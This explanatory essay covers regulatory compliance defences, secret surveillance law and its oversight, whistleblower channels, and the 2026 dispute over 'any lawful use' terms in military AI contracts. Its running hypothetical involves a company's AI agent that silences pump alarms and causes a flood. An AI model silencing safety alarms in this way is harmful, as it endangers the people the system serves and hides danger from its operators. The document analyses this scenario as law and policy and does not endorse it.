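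A drug company can still win if the FDA would have rejected the warning. In *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019), the Supreme Court said the company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA then told the company it wouldn't approve the change. A company that withheld injury reports from the FDA can't meet this test.

The device maker Medtronic won in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). One of its balloon catheters had burst in Charles Riegel's artery after a doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review for devices. The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that Riegel and his wife couldn't sue on the basis that state law required a safer device than the FDA did.

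The two cases differ mainly in the statutes. In 1976, Congress barred states from imposing medical device safety requirements that differ from the federal ones or add to them. It has passed no such clause for prescription drugs.

The depth of the review also matters. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court had allowed a lawsuit over a pacemaker under the same clause. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker as substantially equivalent to an older device. That type of review took an average of 20 hours, compared with about 1,200 for premarket approval. It set no specific safety requirements for the pacemaker, so state law had little to conflict with.

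In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended *Riegel* to pesticides in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label didn't warn about cancer. The Court threw out that claim by seven votes to two. The pesticide statute has a clause much like the one for devices, and Monsanto had to use the label that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, saw the approval as only a judgment that the label was adequate, which new evidence might prove wrong.

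| | Drug label (*Wyeth*) | Medical device (*Riegel*) | Pesticide label (*Durnell*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the statute forbid extra state requirements? | No | Yes | Yes, for labels |
| Could the maker make the change alone? | Yes | Not if it affected safety | No |
| What had the agency examined? | Little about the injection method | The device's safety and effectiveness | The cancer risk, repeatedly |
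| Did the injured person's claim survive? | Yes | No | No, but claims not based on warnings can |

The law firm Dechert expects the ruling to help companies in other industries governed by similar clauses, such as makers of cosmetics and over-the-counter drugs. But in *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), the law professor Michael Herz cautions that the ruling depended on one provision of one statute. It didn't establish that states can never impose liability for a product that a federal agency has found safe.

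Congress hasn't attached a clause of this kind to CAISI's tests of AI models. If the engineer's company were sued over the flood, it could offer the test results as evidence that it had taken care, and the homeowner's lawyer could ask whether the tests had covered pumps.

A clause like the one for pesticides would weaken one of a company's reasons to disclose bad news. According to a commentary from insurance publisher IRMI, the dissent in *Durnell* warned that manufacturers may have less incentive to seek label changes when new risks emerge. The majority pointed to other safeguards. Manufacturers must report harmful effects to the EPA even after approval, or face civil and criminal penalties. Anyone can also petition the agency to change or cancel a registration because of new evidence, and can go to court if it refuses. The reporting duty works only if the EPA can find out what a company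 has withheld, which may take an insider.

### When the government chose the design

Another defence protects companies that build what the government orders. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia Beach in 1983 but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded the father $725,000 from the manufacturer.

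In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a supplier of military equipment isn't liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions hold:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

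The first two conditions are meant to ensure that a government officer considered the design feature. The majority reasoned that choosing military equipment involves trade-offs, such as between safety and combat effectiveness, that juries shouldn't second-guess. If a procurement officer orders helicopters by model number and they happen to have outward-opening hatches, the government has made no real choice about the hatch, so the defence doesn't apply.

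The third condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose dangers even when disclosure might lose them the contract. Suppose the engineer's company also sells its agent to an Army base, under specifications that let it silence alarms. If the company tells the Army what the July logs show, it has a 30% chance of losing a contract worth $10 million, an expected loss of $3 million. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance of an accident that causes $50 million in damage, or $5 million in expected damage. Without the third condition, the company would never have to pay for that damage, so staying silent would save it money.

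With the condition, the expected cost of silence rises to $5 million if the victims are certain to find out what the company knew. If they have only an even chance, it falls to $2.5 million, and silence is again cheaper than telling the Army. If a dated report from the engineer raised their chance to 90%, silence would cost $4.5 million, and the company would do better to tell the Army.

But the condition covers only dangers that the supplier actually knows about. Justice William Brennan objected in his dissent that a company could escape liability for a defect any competent engineer would have found, as long as the company itself missed it. He thought approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an officer who hadn't noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. The majority rejected a stricter rule that would also have required a contractor with more than a minimal part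 in the design to tell the government about safer alternatives. It did so partly because it didn't want to discourage contractors from helping with designs.

Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, so what the engineer's logs show may already count as the company's knowledge. Her written report makes that knowledge much harder for the company to deny.

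In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court stressed the limits of the defence in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. In 2016, a Taliban operative working for a military contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan set off a bomb that killed five people. The Army had screened him and approved his employment despite learning of his past involvement with the Taliban. Winston Hencely, a soldier disabled by the blast, sued the contractor for failing to supervise the operative. The Court let the case continue because *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the very thing that the lawsuit challenges. The Army had approved hiring the man, but it had also told the contractor to escort him around the base and keep him in constant view.

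### When the government keeps paying

Insiders can also bring their own lawsuits over approved work, as Jackson did under the False Claims Act. The company's lie has to be material, meaning roughly that it could have affected the government's decision to pay.

*Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) began with the death of Yarushka Rivera, a teenager who had a seizure after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. A counsellor at the clinic told her parents that few of the staff were licensed and that supervision was minimal. Her parents sued, arguing that the clinic had defrauded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, by billing for treatment without disclosing this.

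The Supreme Court allowed claims of this kind but set a demanding test for materiality. If the government pays in full although it actually knows that the company has broken a requirement, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement wasn't material. A company can then argue that the official who heard the complaint and kept paying didn't think the violation mattered.

This is reasonable evidence about why the government paid, but much weaker evidence about safety. An agency may keep paying a bad clinic because its patients have nowhere else to go, or because it heard an allegation and didn't check it. When the Escobar case returned to a lower court, the judges distinguished between knowing that someone has alleged a violation and knowing that it happened. They found no evidence that Massachusetts had paid these claims with actual knowledge of the violations, and let the family's case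 proceed.

An insider's fraud claim therefore depends partly on what the agency received and when. Payments the agency made before it learned of a violation don't show whether it would have objected. If she gave the agency documents that prove the violation and it kept paying for another year, her claim becomes much harder to win, even though she acted responsibly.

### Compliance defences in AI and European law

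Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, includes a limited defence. The act forbids developing or deploying AI with certain intentions, such as inciting people to harm themselves. A company isn't liable if it discovers its own violation through testing or feedback. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially follows a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

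An employee's report could count as feedback, so the act gives companies a reason to welcome one. But only the Texas attorney general can sue under the act, and the act's defence applies to those lawsuits, so it wouldn't help the engineer's company against the homeowner.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence.

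Violating a rule again carries more legal weight than complying with one. If a product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, a court presumes that the product was defective unless the company rebuts this. Compliance with legal requirements is a complete defence only if it caused the defect. The defence might apply if a law required the company to make its agent silence alarms. A regulator's permission to connect the agent to the pumps wouldn't be enough, because the company could have kept the alarms on.

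The directive also stops a software maker from escaping liability by arguing that a defect appeared after the sale, if the defect came from an update under the maker's control. A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That test is objective, so the company couldn't rely on the fact that its executives hadn't read the July logs. If a company refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

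### What the engineer can tell her manager

The engineer's manager may worry that passing on the July logs will create evidence against the company. If the company ignored the report, the homeowner's lawyers could use it to show that the company knew about the danger. But the logs exist whether or not anyone forwards them, and a jury can find the company negligent for failing to act on a danger it should have known about.

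She can also point out that a company can lose its best defences by staying silent. A military supplier loses the protection of *Boyle* if it hides a known danger from the government, and a drug maker can't rely on the FDA's refusal of a warning unless it gave the agency the full reasons for the warning. In a fraud case, a company can't argue that the government knew and kept paying if the government never knew. None of these defences would apply in a private lawsuit over a town's water main, but telling the utility would still help. The utility could disconnect the agent before a main burst, and if it didn't, the company would at least have evidence that it had acted responsibly.

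If the Army reads the logs and tells the company to leave the agent running, the company may keep its defence under *Boyle*, and someone injured in a later accident may get no compensation from the company. The engineer's report would then have helped protect her employer without making anyone safer. The Army still needs such reports, because it can't fix a danger it doesn't know about.

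## Does approval count when the legal reasoning behind it is secret?

If the homeowner's claim over his flooded house reaches a verdict, the rulings will normally be public, so anyone can check whether they dealt with the alarms. Some surveillance programmes rely on secret interpretations of the law, which outsiders can't check. People can read the whole statute and still not know what the government thinks it permits. Courts and agency lawyers write these interpretations in classified opinions, and companies hand over their customers' data because a court or an agency has ordered them to.

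In the United States, many of these secret legal interpretations come from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Congress created it in 1978 to approve warrants against foreign agents, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 it also began interpreting surveillance laws in secret, according to The Intercept's *ACLU Wants Secret Surveillance Laws Made Public* (2016). The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, found in 2016 that the government was still withholding 25 to 30 significant opinions and orders from 2003 to 2013.

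### How "relevant" came to cover almost every call

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask the surveillance court for orders to obtain business records. From March 2006 the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". Most readers would probably have taken this to mean records about a suspect, such as a hotel bill.

Two months later, the government used Section 215 to ask for records of nearly all the calls handled by certain American phone companies. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting them since late 2001 on President George W. Bush's authority alone. Government lawyers admitted that a substantial portion of the records had nothing to do with terrorists, but argued that all of them were relevant because analysts could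 trace unknown terrorists' contacts only if the NSA already held the records in bulk. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, sets out this argument from the government's filings in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014).

Analysts could start from a suspicious number and follow contacts three steps out. If each number had been in touch with 100 others, with no overlap, the third step would reach a million numbers.

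Judge Malcolm Howard approved the request on 24 May 2006. Much of his ten-page order dealt with how the NSA must store and search the records, and no opinion explained why Section 215 allowed the collection. The government's memorandum had left out some obvious difficulties, and no opposing lawyer was there to raise them. Section 215 provides for records to go to the FBI, not the NSA, and it doesn't mention records that a company hasn't created yet. Another statute forbids phone companies to share customer records with the government except in listed circumstances, which don't include Section 215 orders.

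The court renewed its approval about every 90 days. According to a government white paper of August 2013, 14 judges had approved the programme a total of 34 times. None had written an opinion explaining the legal basis until Judge Claire Eagan did on 29 August 2013. That was 12 weeks after the Guardian revealed the programme using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

The judges also relied on a false description of what the NSA was doing. In January 2009, Justice Department officials discovered that NSA software was checking new call records against a list of nearly 18,000 phone numbers. Fewer than 2,000 of those numbers met the court's standard of suspicion, and several officials had made sworn statements to the court that turned out to be wrong. The oversight board found no bad faith and blamed the programme's size and complexity.

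### What happened when outsiders could examine the reading

Three of the board's five members concluded in 2014 that Section 215 gave the programme no adequate legal basis. They thought the government's reading of "relevant" was circular and had no limit. If records are relevant just because a search works better with more data, almost any collection of records is relevant. The other two members disagreed that the programme was illegal, according to a New York Times article by Charlie Savage quoted in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report says NSA bulk metadata collection*.

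The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a customer of one of the phone companies, sued soon after Snowden's disclosure. A trial judge upheld the programme, but in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015) a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 didn't authorise it. The court reasoned that records must be relevant to a particular inquiry, and that the government couldn't store everyone's records in case an inquiry came up later. The government argued that Congress had accepted its reading of Section 215 by renewing it in 2010 and 2011. The court replied that Congress couldn't have endorsed a programme that many of its members, and the whole public, didn't know about. Congress voted to end the bulk collection the month after the ruling.

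In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), an appeals court in California agreed that the programme had broken the statute, and thought it might have been unconstitutional too. Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, was appealing his conviction for sending money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. Officials had publicly cited his case as a success for the programme, but the judges read the classified record and found that it didn't support the impression those statements gave. They still upheld his conviction, because the phone records hadn't tainted the evidence at his trial.

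If these appeals courts were right, the surveillance court's 34 approvals provide much less support than 34 independent approvals would. If each review had had an independent 50% chance of rejecting an unlawful programme, the chance of the programme surviving all 34 would have been about one in 17 billion. But each judge could rely on the earlier approvals and on much the same government filings, so an insider would have done better to treat the 34 approvals as not much more than one.

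### The Justice Department lawyers who withdrew an approval

The government lawyers who argued for bulk collection in 2006 cited a July 2004 surveillance court decision about internet records. A 2009 report by the inspectors general of five agencies describes the dispute inside the Justice Department that led to that decision.

After the September 11 attacks, Bush authorised the NSA to collect some international communications without warrants, along with phone and internet records. John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the opinions approving this. He was the only lawyer in his office who knew about the programme, so none of his colleagues could check his work. When Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin reviewed the opinions in 2003 and 2004, they found that Yoo had misdescribed some of the NSA's activities and failed to address relevant law.

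In March 2004, Attorney General John Ashcroft was seriously ill in hospital. His deputy, James Comey, was acting in his place and refused to certify that the programme was legal. On the evening of 10 March, the White House counsel and chief of staff went to Ashcroft's bedside to ask for his approval, but he also refused. Bush renewed the programme the next day with his counsel's signature instead. Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and several colleagues prepared to resign. After meeting Comey and Mueller on 12 March, Bush agreed to change the programme, and the NSA stopped its bulk collection of internet records later that month.

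The officials who inherited the approval didn't treat the question as settled, even though the approval had come from the right office and been renewed every 30 to 45 days for more than two years. They knew less than Yoo about why he had written the opinions as he did, but they could read the opinions and compare them with what the NSA was doing. Comey also had far more leverage than an ordinary insider because his signature mattered to the White House.

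The public gained much less from the dispute. Comey and his colleagues had forced the government to find a better legal basis for collecting internet records, but when the surveillance court allowed the collection to resume in July under a different statute, its opinion was secret too.

### The opinion of 17 March 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The surveillance court approves the programme once a year but doesn't review each target. There were more than 291,000 targets in 2024, according to *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance* (Wyden, 2026). Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, has long criticised the programme. Agencies inevitably collect messages from Americans who talk to the targets, and the FBI can search for those messages under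 certain rules.

On 17 March 2026, the court authorised another year of collection in an opinion that is still secret. The public knows some of what it contains, with varying degrees of certainty:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The court authorised collection until March 2027 | Widely confirmed; senators of both parties refer to the opinion, and collection continues under it |
| The court found "major compliance problems" | Wyden's statement in the Senate |
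| The problems involved tools that filter search results | Press reports based on government talking points for Congress and unnamed sources |
| The Justice Department is appealing | Press reports; no outcome is public |
| How many Americans the problems affected, and why the judge still approved the programme | Not public |

According to The American Prospect (2026), which relayed the New York Times's report, the Trump administration's talking points described an order to re-engineer the filters to follow the rules on searching for Americans. An analyst might search for a foreign target's messages, then narrow the results to those involving one American. The judge reportedly considered that second step a search for the American, which should have required approval, a written reason and a record.

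A 2026 staff report from the oversight board gives a milder account. According to the summary in the Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), nobody originally regarded the narrowing as a separate search, but the Justice Department later decided it was one, and the FBI now records and restricts it accordingly. Jake Laperruque argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the filters let agencies avoid audits and leave searches out of the annual count. Both accounts could be accurate about the past. But the opinion might explain why, if the FBI had already fixed the problem, the court reportedly ordered new filters in March and the government reportedly appealed.

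The filters also make the official record harder to interpret. Eight days after the ruling, a government fact sheet said the FBI followed the rules in 98.9% of its searches for Americans, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The FBI counted about 7,400 such searches in 2025. At that rate, about 81 of them broke the rules. If analysts also made 2,000 uncounted searches with the filters, all of them against the rules, the true compliance rate would be about 78%. The 2,000 is hypothetical because no outsider knows the real number.

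By law, the government had 180 days, until 13 September, to release the opinion or a summary of its legal conclusions. The Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee and its Democratic vice chairman had already asked for the opinion by 15 May. The government had still released neither when the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued to obtain the opinion on 24 November.

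Section 702 lapsed on 12 June after the House rejected a short extension, but the law lets collection continue until the court's yearly authorisation ends. Companies that refuse to comply risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to WBJB's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, one of the programme's leading critics, told the station that companies must still obey. An engineer at one of these companies can therefore be sure that the order is binding without knowing whether the judge thought the government had followed the rules.

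### Wyden's separate warning

Wyden says the government also relies on a secret reading of Section 702 that "directly affects the privacy rights of Americans". Several administrations have refused to declassify it. Some journalists assumed he meant the March opinion, but sources told Mother Jones that he meant a different classified opinion (*Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law*). Wyden also listed the two as separate problems in a Senate speech on 16 April (*FISA*, 2026). He has written a classified explanation that other senators can read in a secure room.

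Goitein points out that Wyden warned in 2011 that the government had a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, and that Snowden's documents proved him right two years later. That makes his new warning more credible, but outsiders still can't tell how many people the interpretation affects or how far it departs from the statute. The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability* (2026) reports that another member of Congress, Republican Representative Thomas Massie, posted that he had read Wyden's letter and the March opinion and had to vote against renewal.

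Wyden gives another example of secret law, in which officials promised to use less power than Congress gave them. In 2024, Congress let the government order more kinds of companies and people to help with Section 702 collection. Wyden says the new wording could cover someone who repairs a cable box. The Biden administration promised to use it only in narrow circumstances, but kept those circumstances secret. The Justice Department has since assured the oversight board that it applies the wording only to services that an earlier court ruling had unexpectedly excluded. If so, the secret reading protects people, but a later administration could drop it without the cable repairer knowing.

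### Must law be public to bind anyone?

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that secret rules could fail to be law at all. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he imagined a king called Rex who tries to make laws and fails in eight ways. Two of these are keeping rules secret from the people they apply to and publishing rules that officials don't follow. Fuller argued that if a country fails totally in any of the eight ways, it has no legal system and its citizens have no moral duty to obey.

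Fuller recognised that hardly anyone reads statutes. He thought publishing them still mattered because many people copy the few who know the rules, and because critics need to know the rules to challenge them or to catch officials breaking them.

Fuller's point about obedience is a weak objection to a secret reading of Section 215. The reading didn't require ordinary Americans to do anything, so they couldn't disobey it by accident, and the phone companies received orders telling them what to do. His worry about officials who depart from the published rules fits much better, because the published rule required records to be relevant to an investigation and officials collected nearly all phone records.

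Goitein makes a more political argument in *The New Era of Secret Law* (2016), the Brennan Center report that counted the withheld opinions. She distinguishes secret facts from secret law. A government may need to hide whom it is watching, but if it also hides the rule that lets it watch them, voters can't object to the rule or ask their representatives to change it. *Unlikely allies ask U.S. Supreme Court to hear case on "secret law"*, from the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, adds that people can't challenge a ruling in court if they don't know about it. Neither argument has persuaded the surveillance court to open its files. In March 2020 it ruled that the public has no First Amendment right to see its opinions, as the ACLU explains.

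Many legal philosophers would reject Fuller's stronger claim, because they think a rule is valid if the right body made it in the right way. They can still agree with Goitein that a secret rule lacks legitimacy. An insider may then have a legal duty to comply with an order but little reason to accept it as a fair settlement of the dispute.

### The case for secret review

Defenders can answer that these programmes had oversight despite their secrecy. Independent judges approved the collection of phone records, the intelligence committees knew about it, and Congress renewed the statute twice. In a representative democracy, voters delegate many decisions that they never see. The surveillance court's review has also improved since 2015, when it became able to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government. The Volokh Conspiracy credits one of these lawyers with alerting the court to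 a privacy risk in the vetting of foreign travellers, after which the rules limited what the NSA could share.

The history of Section 215 weakens this answer for the years before 2015. Former judges of the court told the oversight board that they were comfortable hearing only from the government about individual suspects, but that opposing arguments would have greatly helped them judge whole new programmes. In Congress, committee members knew far more than their colleagues. In 2011, the House Intelligence Committee didn't pass the government's briefing paper to the rest of the House before the vote on renewal. Under Estlund's conditions for a fair procedure, such secrecy counts against the decision itself.

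Defenders of the secrecy also argue that terrorists who know the rules can avoid surveillance. This is plausible for details. If officials announced exactly which kinds of company they can compel to help, a careful target would use a different kind. It is much less plausible for a general rule such as "the NSA may collect everyone's phone records". The main rules of Section 702 are public and newspapers have covered the programme heavily since 2013, yet the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on information collected under it.

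Publicity about the phone records programme would also have done little harm to counterterrorism. The oversight board couldn't find one case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The board's proposed test seems a reasonable compromise. Operations can stay secret, but the government shouldn't run a continuing programme that affects Americans' rights based on a reading of the law that is "not apparent from a natural reading of the text".

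### What could an insider have known?

A phone company technician who set up the daily transfer of records to the NSA in 2007 could have seen that the order covered nearly every customer, and she could have looked up the word "relevant" in the statute. That would have been enough to make her suspicious. But she wouldn't have known that the judge wrote no opinion, that the government's lawyers skipped the hardest questions, or that the NSA was checking the records against a list it shouldn't have been using. For all she knew, a long and careful opinion answered all her doubts. It would be hard to blame her for complying, and the oversight board saw no evidence that the phone companies had relied on the orders in bad faith.

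Even her company's lawyers might not have learned much more by asking. In 2014, a company challenging a Section 702 order asked to read earlier opinions that the government had cited against it. The surveillance court refused, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The company lost its challenge. The ACLU's *This Secret Court Opinion Reveals Mystery Tech Firm Challenged NSA Surveillance Order* says the case seems to have concerned an expansion of the surveillance, and that the details of the expansion remain secret.

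An NSA programmer who worked on the list of 18,000 numbers was in a much stronger position, if she had read the court's order. She could compare the court's rule with what the software did, without needing a view on what "relevant" meant. The same goes for an FBI analyst who noticed that a filter brought up an American's messages without the record the rules required. Insiders can often show that an agency is breaking a secret rule. It is usually much harder for them to show that the rule misreads the statute, unless they are lawyers with access to the opinion, as Goldsmith and Philbin were.

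The water company's engineer might face this problem if she moved to a company whose AI model sorts intercepted messages for an intelligence agency. Wyden asked several leading AI companies whether agencies could use their products to analyse bulk information about Americans, and none denied it. If her new manager says that government lawyers have approved the work, she learns that somebody with a security clearance thinks it is legal, but not which limits the lawyers assumed. The model she is building may exceed those limits. Companies that supply AI to the armed forces face a similar difficulty, because their contracts permit "any lawful use".

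### Where to take a classified concern

Publishing classified information is usually a crime, even if it exposes an unlawful programme. Prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act in June 2013, and the charges remained after courts ruled against the programme he had exposed.

Intelligence employees and contractors can lawfully take an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law in a classified programme, to an inspector general. Mere disagreement with a policy doesn't count. Under a 1998 law, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible and then passes it to the head of the agency. The agency head has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, the employee can contact the committees directly, but must first tell the inspector general and follow the agency's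 security instructions.

A secret legal interpretation can delay even a complaint made through this procedure. In August 2019, an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from the congressional intelligence committees because the Office of Legal Counsel had advised him that it didn't meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. That advice stayed secret for about three weeks. The committees received the complaint in late September, after its existence had become public.

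Intelligence employees have weaker protection from retaliation than most federal workers. The Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't cover the intelligence agencies. Congress barred retaliation against their employees in 2014 and extended this to contractors in 2018, but complaints go to officials inside the executive branch instead of a court. Thomas Drake, an NSA executive, spoke to congressional investigators and the Defense Department's inspector general about the agency's programmes before he contacted a reporter. In 2010, prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. They dropped those charges the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

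These channels work best for an insider who knows facts that the overseers don't. The NSA programmer could have told an inspector general about the list of numbers, and a committee could have asked the court whether it knew. The phone technician would have complained that the government had misread "relevant". An inspector general would probably have replied that the court had approved the reading, and the intelligence committees already knew about it. A senator who agreed with her could have done little more than Wyden did in 2011, when he told the public that a secret interpretation existed but not what it was.

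The technician may not have had access to the intelligence channel, because a company that receives a court order isn't necessarily a contractor. She could still have taken her doubts to the company's lawyers, since the company, unlike its staff, can challenge an order before the surveillance court. Goitein told WBJB that the court has 30 days to resolve such a challenge under Section 702. She expects that if a company refused to comply after the June lapse, the court would soon order it to do so.

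## What does permission for "any lawful use" settle when AI is sold to the military?

A company that sells AI to the American armed forces may have only a contract that permits "any lawful use", whereas the phone companies that handed over their customers' records had a court order. The military's own lawyers will usually be the first to decide what the contract's phrase includes. Early in 2026, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded this term from its AI suppliers. Anthropic refused, and the department banned its products. OpenAI agreed, on conditions that it says preserve much the same limits Anthropic wanted.

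### From the demand to the ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't see how the defence department used Claude, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department didn't treat the limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

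That autumn, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address".

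On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label no American company had received before, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The court later pointed out that these threats conflict, because using the act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security.

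Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the department.

### The contract language that OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes extracts from the contract. The company published them on 28 February, and on 2 March it added language on surveillance.

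| Subject | Published wording | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Use in general | "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law" | Who interprets the law |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | The department's own policy |
| Surveillance of Americans (added 2 March) | "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" | What counts as intentional, and as surveillance |
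| Data bought from companies (added 2 March) | No deliberate tracking, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" | What counts as deliberate tracking |

The extracts don't name anyone who would settle a disagreement about what is lawful. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department broke it, but it would first have to find out about the breach. The department's lawyers may also advise it in secret, as government lawyers did about phone records.

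OpenAI responds to the worry that the rules could change by saying that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today". In *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, anonymous critics who consulted an expert in national security law dispute this. They point out that the opening permission for "all lawful purposes" has no date, and they doubt that later clauses override it. The published wording supports them on autonomous weapons. The limit on directing weapons applies wherever department policy "requires" human control, and that sentence has no date. The wording does cite the 25 January 2023 version of the department's weapons directive, but in a sentence about testing.

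### Analysing data that companies sell

American agencies can buy large collections of personal data from companies and analyse them, even when they would need a court's permission to demand the same information. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main enforceable exception covers certain mobile phone location data, because of a 2018 Supreme Court decision.

For most of the time these rules have existed, cost limited what anyone could do with the data. Suppose an agency buys 1,000 messages from each of 10 million people. An analyst who reads one message every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, gets through 720,000. Reading all 10 billion in a year would take nearly 14,000 analysts. If an AI model could read each message for a hundredth of a cent, reading them all would cost $1 million. The critics imagine a government using such a model to give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.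 Old keyword searches could find a dissident's name, but they missed people who avoided using it.

The critics could find nothing in OpenAI's contract to prevent a loyalty score for every citizen, but they seem to have written before the company announced new language that bans deliberately monitoring Americans through bought data. Such a score would be hard to reconcile with that ban. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, won't use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

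In less obvious cases, the published wording can be read two ways. Suppose military analysts buy social media data to look for foreign propaganda and ask the model to rate how suspicious each account is. Most of the accounts belong to Americans. A department lawyer might say that the analysts are looking for foreigners and aren't deliberately monitoring anyone else. An employee might answer that the model has rated millions of Americans.

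OpenAI also says the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Even if sincere, this assurance may mean less than the public assumes. The critics say agencies have used "collecting" to mean searching a database rather than building one, which let a director of national intelligence deny under oath that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans.

### What is an "appropriate" level of human judgment?

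DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". Astral Codex Ten reports that the US government has called it "a flexible term" whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon.

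One commander might look at each target for a minute before approving a strike. Another might authorise drones to attack, for six hours, any vehicle in a given area that the software identifies as military. Both have exercised some judgment, but the directive's phrase doesn't make clear whether the second has exercised enough. Some flexibility is reasonable because a ship's missile defences may have to fire faster than a person can react. But the department decides what is appropriate for its own weapons, and it can rewrite the directive. The critics know of no statute that specifically regulates autonomous weapons, although general laws on the use of force still apply.

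Even a correct legal answer doesn't resolve Amodei's concern about reliability. Suppose 10,000 vehicles are in an area and 100 of them are military. A model identifies 95 of the military vehicles and mistakes only 1% of the 9,900 civilian ones for military. It marks 194 vehicles for attack, of which 99, or 51%, are civilian. Months earlier, a lawyer could have truthfully said that no law bans autonomous weapons. But the laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, so test results showing these error rates might change the lawyer's advice if someone passed them on.

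### Who should set the limits?

The government's argument for "any lawful use" is partly about democracy. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law, and courts can sometimes review what officials do. Nobody elected Amodei, and citizens can't appeal against a supplier's terms of use. A different company might use the same power to forbid a use that most voters support, such as defending an ally.

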